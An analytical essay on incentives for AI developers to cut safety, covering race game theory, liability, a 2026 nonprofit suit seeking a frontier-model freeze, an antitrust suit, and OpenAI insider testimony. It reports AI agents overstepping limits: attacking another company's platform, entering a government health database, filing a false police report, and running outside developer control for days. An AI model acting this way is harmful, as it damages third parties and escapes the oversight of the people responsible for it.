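Frontier developers publish their models' test scores and can try one another's products, so they are probably closest to the bottom row. Secrecy as a remedy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model is dangerous, because they need much of the same information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust to reduce enmity, and encouraging teams to merge so that there are fewer of them.

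### When restraint can last

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected than if both did. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this is true. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risks. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

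Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to come first, but one that stays careful while the other accelerates has only a 20% chance of doing so. The table shows the expected value for a country of each combination.

| What the country and its rival do | If the shared cost is 10 | If the shared cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
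| Both stay careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It stays careful alone | 26 | −4 |

Which game the two countries are in depends on whether the cost is above or below the expected gain from accelerating alone, which is 24 here. With a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 40, a country accelerates only if it expects its rival to, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

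Their report assumes that governments steer the firms, so it is not directly about companies. A prisoner's dilemma may well be more likely between companies than between countries. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it takes less of the damage into account than a country, which has to live with most of the damage on its own territory.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game of many rounds, each with some chance of AGI, in which developers earn ordinary returns until it arrives. Careful development can then last even when the shared cost is only 10, if it earns more before AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, being careful has to earn about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, it has to earn 14 more. Customers who pay a little extra for caution could therefore restrain a race while AGI seems distant, but their influence shrinks as it gets closer.

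A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to companies as well as countries. It argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI and how bad that would be. For example, if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only while the chance is below 10%. Above that, each side prefers to hold back if it can be sure the other will. The essay notes that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

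If they believe those numbers, and think losing control would be that much worse than winning would be good, they have a self-interested reason to want a mutual halt. But their estimates don't show how much they value winning. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader may see fast development as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

Even with an agreement, each side would have to check that the others were complying. This qualifies the claim that the industry has put profit before safety. A company may be right that it can't safely slow down alone, but it can still propose a joint limit, accept inspections or support a law. Whether it has done these things is better evidence of its priorities than the fact that it kept developing AI.

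### When safety pays

Neither model includes customers who choose between safe and unsafe products, and the simpler one also has no courts or regulators. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe that markets, liability and regulation normally give companies reasons to make products safe, but argue that competition may leave those reasons too weak in the case of AI.

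Markets reward safety when buyers can recognise it and would be harmed without it. A bank will notice if a Northmoor agent misroutes payments, and will switch to another developer. The bank has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital, and no easy way to find out. This is consistent with Tsoy's result that model providers may invest too little in safety.

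Accidents can also cause a developer to lose its lead. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that minor ones could provoke a public backlash and stall progress, which would make acceleration less attractive than in their model. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise describes competition as a marathon in which success depends on the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, good risk management is an advantage. The argument is convincing for frequent, survivable accidents, which drive customers from careless companies to careful ones, but less so for a rare catastrophe, because a careless company can look like the better-run business for years.

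Liability works when the injured person can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it was not negligent, as tiger owners must in many places. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the idea gained support in autumn 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents. Kahn warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Strict liability also does little about harms that exceed a company's assets. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

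Regulation can bind every competitor at once. In the example with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, if the law forbids any safety level below 0.95, the weaker team can score no better than −0.45, while the stronger team scores −0.4 with full precautions. The stronger team then has no reason to cut precautions, so the risk is zero even though the law allows less than complete safety. The rule fails if regulators can't measure the safety level, s, or if a third team works where the law doesn't apply.

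### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the judge to stop all five competitors from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

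According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the proposed order would forbid systems more capable than each company's best on the day of filing, as well as AI that autonomously conducts or directs research into more capable AI. Under such an order, the companies could keep selling their existing products.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

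- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that these practices create a public nuisance, a harm to the health or enjoyment of the public at large.

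Much of the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The quotations are stronger evidence about some of the companies than about others.

| Defendant | Warning the plaintiffs quote | Its weakness as evidence about that company |
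|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly"; the statement to investors about insurance | The 25% covers bad futures in general, not only those Anthropic might cause |
| Google | A Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" | The paper is about what AGI could do, not about a Google product |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg's "many important concerns", including keeping control of superintelligence | It names a concern without saying how likely it is |
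| OpenAI | Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | Altman made it before OpenAI existed |
| SpaceX | Musk's "summoning the demon" (2014) and "civilization destruction" (2023) | Both came years before SpaceX merged with xAI |

A court can usually admit a party's own statement as evidence against it, so the plaintiffs have an easier route than Musk had when he tried to present executives' risk estimates through Russell. But the warnings mainly show that the speakers knew of a danger, not that a company cut a particular precaution or did so for money.

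Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no response in court by 13 November.

That September, Florida had made a similar demand, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, and that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". That is a reasonable reply to Florida, because if competition is the problem, restraining one company may only help its competitors, but it is a much weaker reply to a suit that names five developers.

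The same logic limits what the nonprofits could achieve. Under an order against all five developers, none would have to worry about losing ground to the other four, but the order would not bind developers in China or any new American company. Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration had so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of harming the country's ability to compete with China.

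### What the plaintiffs would have to prove about each company

Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge. According to ABC News, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from each company's models. Diverted resources can count as such a loss. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The nonprofits would still have to connect their spending to each defendant, so money that Heat Initiative spent because of an OpenAI incident would not give it a claim against Meta.

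The plaintiffs would also have to show what each company did. In the complaint's first paragraph, every incident for which the company is identified involves OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's platform in July 2026 and got into an Australian government health database, and an Anthropic agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Each incident is evidence against the company whose agents were responsible, but shows at most that a similar failure is possible at Google, Meta or SpaceX, which may use different safeguards.

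Even the incidents that did happen don't all support the order the plaintiffs want. Anthropic described the agent that contacted the Philadelphia police as a "non-frontier research agent", Kahn reported, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. A ban on models more capable than today's best would not have prevented the incident, though better monitoring might have.

A court can treat defendants differently in an industry-wide suit. In an earlier California case, several cities and counties sued five companies over lead paint, also on a theory of public nuisance. After a trial in 2013, the judge held three of them liable and cleared the other two. A judge in the AI case could similarly find against OpenAI for how it ran its tests and dismiss the claims against Meta. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which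 relies on the same statute, avoids the need to separate defendants by naming only OpenAI and describing what went wrong there.

For future harm, the nonprofits need to show that a company's work already creates an unreasonable danger. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of control problems credible but objects that they treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and regulators permit them because people can test, limit and monitor the risks. The comparison would help a defendant that could produce such tests for its own models, but it would be of little help to one whose agents had been outside its control for days before anybody noticed.

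There is also a dispute about whether judges should order a freeze on AI development. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, criticises an August 2026 ruling against Meta and argues that states are using public nuisance law to get judges to redesign services built around speech. A freeze would go further than a design change. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Congress had not regulated the technology and that the companies describe the possible harm as irreversible, so a court that waited for an injury would act too late.

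The nonprofits could win without showing that any defendant put profit before safety, because a practice can be unlawful or a nuisance even if the company adopted it with good motives. They could also lose even if all five companies had put profit before safety, for example because the nonprofits had not lost money.

### Whether safety warnings serve profit

The nonprofits treat the executives' warnings as sincere. Other critics suspect that companies talk about danger for commercial reasons, because it attracts attention by making a product sound powerful, helps large companies shape the rules, and gives a leading company a respectable reason to restrain its rivals.

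The marketing explanation is plausible for only some of the statements. A company that announces that its new model is frighteningly good at hacking is also advertising the model's abilities. But Altman's 2015 remark and Musk's 2014 one came before either man had a chatbot to sell. Their early dates make the remarks weaker as admissions by OpenAI and SpaceX, but better evidence of sincerity. The remarks may still have helped to attract donors and staff to OpenAI once it existed.

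Anthropic's statement about insurance is poor marketing, but lawyers would have wanted it in the filing regardless of what Amodei believed. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue if the harm occurs.

Warnings about AI can also shift blame. In the suit over the July attack, the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, and says the attack was a foreseeable result of the company's decisions. Even a sincere warning about AI in general can be a convenient way for a company to discuss an accident that better supervision would have prevented.

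The charge about rules is easier to test, because it depends on whom a proposed rule would burden. Suppose Northmoor, with revenue of $5 billion, supports compulsory tests that cost every developer $20 million a year. It would pay 0.4% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $30 million would pay two-thirds. If Northmoor also asks for small developers to be exempt, its position is harder to explain as an attempt to keep them out. Opposing the exemption would strengthen that suspicion, though Northmoor may sincerely believe that a small company can build a dangerous model.

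Equally matched rivals can also use rules and public campaigns against each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China in which each side ends up sabotaging the other, even though cooperation would produce the most growth. A company that can't outbuild a rival might similarly try to slow it down with safety requirements.

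### The antitrust suit over slowing down

Paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The suit accuses the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The four named plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country and say slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

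The subscribers date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down so that safety measures could improve. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed that day. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, condemned "private self-serving agreements" between for-profit companies and said AI could "kill us all" if such agreements controlled safety.

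The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, but their leaders had already addressed the legal problem in public statements. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and said it should mediate those conversations or at least enable them. Altman had written that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

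The subscribers have to prove an agreement, because rivals who separately reach the same opinion have not broken antitrust law. Four executives who publicly endorse a slowdown may have made a deal, or may only have expressed a view that none of them intended to act on. Later evidence would help, such as messages about release dates or a simultaneous delay that made no sense for any one company alone.

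If the companies did make an agreement, a safety motive might not make it legal. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. A court could accept that racing makes AI more dangerous and still forbid the companies to end the race by private agreement. Amodei may have requested a waiver because even an agreement made for safety could be illegal, although a company that wanted legal cover for weaker competition would have requested one too.

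The race model helps show how little can be inferred from the fact that a slowdown would benefit the company proposing it. If the earlier teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 have an enmity of 0.5 and no agreement, the leader wins with a safety of 0.2, an outcome worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to its rival. If both agree to take full precautions, the leader still wins, but the outcome is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the rival. The leader gains more, so it has a selfish reason to propose the agreement, but the rival also gains and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to zero.

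A leader who sincerely wanted to escape the race would also have to talk about the danger in public. Askell and colleagues recommend explaining the losses everyone would share from irresponsible development and making sure each side knows that the others understand them. A sincere leader following that advice would be about as likely to write Amodei's essay as one protecting a lead, so the essay is weak evidence of which kind of leader he is.

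We can learn more from what each company does when restraint would hurt its business. Northmoor, for example, could accept inspections that might expose its own failures, or support a limit that would stop its next model while a rival's went ahead. A company using safety to hold back competitors would want the limit set just above its own best model.

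## Former OpenAI staff and directors on safety and products

Incentives can make it likely that a company will trade safety for profit, but usually only someone inside can say whether it did. Most of the insiders who have spoken publicly about this worked at OpenAI. Some complained in 2024, in posts, interviews and an open letter. Others testified under oath in Musk v. Altman, where OpenAI's lawyers could question them.

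### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised that 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 would go to this problem over those four years.

Both men resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, whose testing schedule was also disputed. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it.

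Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to getting 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. His sources were about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. OpenAI gave its fullest answer that summer, after five US senators asked about the promise. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team.

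The original announcement partly supports each side. OpenAI promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team was not entitled to all of it. But that problem is much narrower than "safety". Under Kwon's wording, OpenAI could count toward the promise the computing power it uses to stop ChatGPT from explaining how to make a bomb, which it would need anyway to sell the product.

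It is also unclear how much computing power OpenAI's promise required. For example, if OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 and had 40,000 a year later, the promise would have covered 2,000 chips, only 5% of the later total. Researchers could then have felt short of chips while OpenAI kept its word. OpenAI could also have left most of the computing power to be provided in the fourth year, and in May 2024 three years remained. Kahn's report is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. It is better evidence of how OpenAI allocated its computing power, because the company had called this team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem and, if his sources were right, kept turning down the team's requests.

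OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders left, and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. In October 2024 it also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, who had led that work, wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. Unlike Leike's complaint, which was about OpenAI, Brundage's statement was about the industry.

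### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In the week of Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed it to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He had left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

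Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. He could have known about the clause, but his signature doesn't prove that he did, because chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

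Many companies use such clauses, and one with a good safety record might still want to avoid bad publicity. The agreements matter more for interpreting the silence before May 2024. The people best placed to report a neglected risk at OpenAI had a financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence is little evidence that all was well. Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign, which suggests he believed what he said. He kept the equity in the end.

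In June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories asked AI companies for:

- no agreements that forbid or punish criticism over risks;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
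- a culture in which staff can criticise openly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which is close to the industry-wide claim. They didn't accuse any company of a particular bad decision. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it had an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline meets part of the second request, but it doesn't address the signatories' objection that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

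### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, last on its AGI Readiness team. On 7 May 2026 she testified for Musk that the company had come to focus less on research and more on commercial products, Piedmont Exedra reported. When OpenAI closed her team, its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. About half the team left, according to Sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a copy of a Business Insider report.

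Campbell told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without such work. She could not have seen much of what happened to the work after she left, so she is a better witness to the closures than to OpenAI's claim that it moved the work elsewhere. The shift to products is also to be expected of a company that had no mass-market product in 2021 and one of the world's most popular a few years later. If a company grows from 200 staff to 2,000 and from 20 safety researchers to 60, those researchers will notice that their share of the staff has fallen from 10% to 3%, even though their number has tripled.

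Campbell also worried that the directors who joined after the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. The account given by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, largely supported this. He acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others, according to California Insider, and said he had "proposed mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He thought the challenge was keeping OpenAI from collapsing. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the outgoing directors had technically made the appointments.

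Nadella's testimony is good evidence of commercial pressure, since it comes from the investor who applied it, but it doesn't identify a safety decision that the new directors got wrong. The OpenAI Foundation's board gained some expertise in September 2026, when the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined it. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, because OpenAI's agreement with California required one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. By its own account, though, the agreement did not require that director to be a safety expert, so choosing one counts slightly in OpenAI's favour.

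Under questioning, Campbell conceded that she had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. She said she had feared that OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She also acknowledged that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Both answers weaken any suggestion that OpenAI was unusually careless compared with other companies. They do less to weaken her main point, that OpenAI had fallen below its own earlier standard.

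Campbell conceded less about money. OpenAI argued in its defence that AI takes enormous computing power and that deals like Microsoft's supplied it. Campbell accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Whether she is right depends on whether the mission requires OpenAI to build safe AGI itself. OpenAI's charter says the company will try to do so, which is hardly possible without huge sums, but also that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build it.

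### What the board knew

Most of the other insiders talked about Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" when it fired him, and he was back five days later. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

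Lopatto reported from the trial that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She had said much the same in 2024 (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its success surprised the people who built it. The company may have failed to tell the directors out of carelessness, because the launch looked minor.

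The most specific testimony about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a new model to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to a Verge report reprinted by techyes. AI Directory reported that she had checked with Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account differed from Altman's, and that she made sure the panel reviewed the model anyway.

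Murati could compare what the two men told her, but she couldn't know what Kwon had said to Altman. Altman may have lied, or he may have mistaken a vague answer for a yes. He denied being dishonest in general. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put it to him that business associates had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that."

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and the episode is easy to confuse with an earlier one. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Kokotajlo described this to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it after looking into it. Business Insider, in its account of testimony by Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to fire Altman, reported that GPT-4 Turbo launched in India, which seems to confuse the two episodes.

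Microsoft confirmed the Bing test, so it is one of the best-established facts in the dispute. But Microsoft skipped the review, so the test is mainly evidence about Microsoft. It is evidence about OpenAI only to the extent that OpenAI's leaders knew of the test, or learned of it and did nothing.

### What witnesses saw, inferred or heard

| Testimony | How the witness knew | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
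| Campbell: OpenAI closed two long-term safety teams | Saw it | Allocation of staff |
| Campbell: the company turned from research to products | Inferred it from her years there | Commercial pressure |
| Toner: the board had no notice of ChatGPT | Saw it, as a director | Oversight |
| Toner: Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him | Inferred it from how little the board knew | Altman's motive, though not a financial one |
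| Murati: Altman misreported the lawyers' view on a safety review | Heard both men's accounts | A specific decision |
| McCauley: other leaders were copying Altman's dishonesty | Heard it from others | Company culture |
| Sutskever: Y Combinator had pushed Altman out | Heard it from Murati, who had heard it from a colleague | Altman's character |

Sutskever's evidence shows how much the last column can depend on the middle one. In autumn 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he says that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had not asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the model had gone to the Deployment Safety Board or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo named people the directors might want to speak to, but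 he could not recall any discussion about speaking to them.

Sutskever's claim about Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had passed through two people before it reached him, and he did not check it. Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder, has said that the incubator only asked Altman to choose between his two jobs. When asked about relying on such material, Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

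He had also been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He had largely made up his mind by the time he collected the screenshots. Anyone building a case that way will leave out the times Altman told everybody the same thing.

For the same reason, the three witnesses' accounts of the GPT-4 Turbo episode are not independent of one another. Sutskever heard about it from Murati, and McCauley had received Sutskever's memo, so if Murati was mistaken, they probably all were. Reporters who watched the same recording also differ on what Murati said. Khaleej Times reports that she said Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that she said this about Musk. The first version fits the rest of her testimony better.

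Some of what Sutskever said was firsthand. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a fellow researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati similarly complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Because both describe the same habit from separate experience, this claim is much more credible than anything in the memo that Sutskever took on trust.

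### Why the court excluded the 2024 posts

Before the trial, OpenAI asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to exclude a series of posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former executive gave his reasons for leaving. Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded them as hearsay, so the jury never saw them. She did not name the executive, but the date and description match Leike's posts, which are among the best-known insider statements.

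Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the hearing that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. US courts generally exclude it because the speaker was not under oath and the other side cannot question them. With only the posts in evidence, OpenAI's lawyers could not have asked Leike how much computing power his team had requested, who had refused it and why, or whether he was already planning to join Anthropic, as he did later that month.

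One exception, for a party's own statements, also covers what a company's employees say about their work while still employed. Leike had written that the previous day was his last, so it probably didn't cover his posts. Musk's lawyers made a different argument, that they wanted the posts only to show that Musk had had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn earlier, which would have helped him with the deadline for suing. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that, by Musk's own account, he had reached that conclusion and hired lawyers to investigate in 2023.

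She applied the same rule to press articles. McCauley could not be used to introduce a Wall Street Journal story about Altman's firing, because she hadn't written it. But Toner could answer questions about an Economist article on AI regulation, because she had written it with McCauley.

Leike may still have been right. Readers outside the court can give his posts some weight, since he led the team in question and wrote soon after the events. Kahn's report may not be independent confirmation, because his unnamed sources may have included Leike or people who had heard the story from him.

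### Brockman's notes and the need for money

Greg Brockman's private notes avoid most of these problems because they record what a decision-maker was thinking at the time. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a for-profit company with a social purpose. Gonzalez Rogers cited the note in January 2026 when she let Musk's fraud claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless.

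The note shows that Brockman thought a switch to profit was possible soon. Musk's lawyers took it as proof of deliberate deception, but it could also have been written by someone unwilling to make a promise he might break. Either way, it is about OpenAI's legal form and its honesty with a donor. Neither the note nor Brockman's journal entry about becoming a billionaire is about safety, though together they support the claim that money influenced the decision to seek profit.

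The history partly supports Altman's defence that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money. OPB reports that the founders, including Musk, decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract funding. Musk's agreement is better evidence than Altman's word because Musk is now his opponent. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for computing and staff, with a cap on investors' returns, and that Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023.

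The argument is harder to apply to 2025, when OpenAI removed the cap, because it had already raised billions with the cap in place. But it now needed far more, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, which put it under clear commercial pressure. Whether restructuring meant choosing profit over safety depends on what OpenAI gave up in return for the money.

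The trial did little to answer that. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk on how nonprofits should behave, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in its deals without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer said it could have had more. Both were talking about the nonprofit's wealth, which doesn't show whether the company it controls rushes its tests.

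### Who speaks and what they stand to gain

Former employees who speak out are not a random sample. Suppose Northmoor has 40 safety researchers, and 10 of them think the company neglects safety. If 6 of those 10 and 3 of the other 30 leave, two-thirds of the leavers are critics, although only a quarter of the original group were. Critics are also more likely to call a reporter. An observer would therefore hear mostly complaints, even though most of the safety researchers didn't think the company neglected safety.

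Exit agreements and fear of dismissal discourage current and former staff from criticizing OpenAI. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

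The researchers know what they shared but can only infer why their managers objected. OpenAI knows why, but it has an incentive to give the most respectable explanation. The messages to METR would help settle the question. The researchers fear that the firings have made colleagues less willing to speak, which could happen even if OpenAI had a good reason for them.

The number of critics is weak evidence about OpenAI on its own, because it depends so much on who leaves and who dares to talk. The rate at which safety staff leave each developer, relative to the size of its teams, would be more useful. A witness's details are also more useful than their verdict, because other people can check them. Murati, for example, named two conversations and a panel that kept, or should have kept, records of its work.

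Nearly all of these people have financial interests that complicate their evidence. Murati runs her own AI start-up. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI but holds an indirect one through Y Combinator, and Musk's lawyers pointed to Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, including Stripe, Cerebras and Helion (Axios). The roughly 700 employees who called for Altman's return also had a financial interest, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and his firing endangered the sale.

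Sutskever founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which gives him a reason to criticize OpenAI. But he testified that he still had a stake in OpenAI, that it had gained value since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Those ties give him a reason to avoid harming the company, so his confirmation of the memo deserves more weight than the same statement from Zilis would.

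OpenAI's lawyers also asked about Toner's sympathies. Sutskever recalled that in October 2023 she had published an article praising Anthropic. On the weekend after the firing, he said, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and Toner seemed the most supportive. Her article and her support for the merger could reflect either favouritism towards a rival or a sincere belief that Anthropic was the safer company.

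### Whether dishonesty is evidence about profit

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation had found the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion and published only a summary. Gonzalez Rogers did not let OpenAI's witnesses tell the jury about an independent investigation. Still, Toner's own account is mostly about trust, and Murati wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

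A boss who tells each executive what they want to hear may just dislike conflict. If conflict-averse leaders do this about as often as greedy ones, even a well-documented habit of dishonesty would barely change the odds that Altman put profit first.

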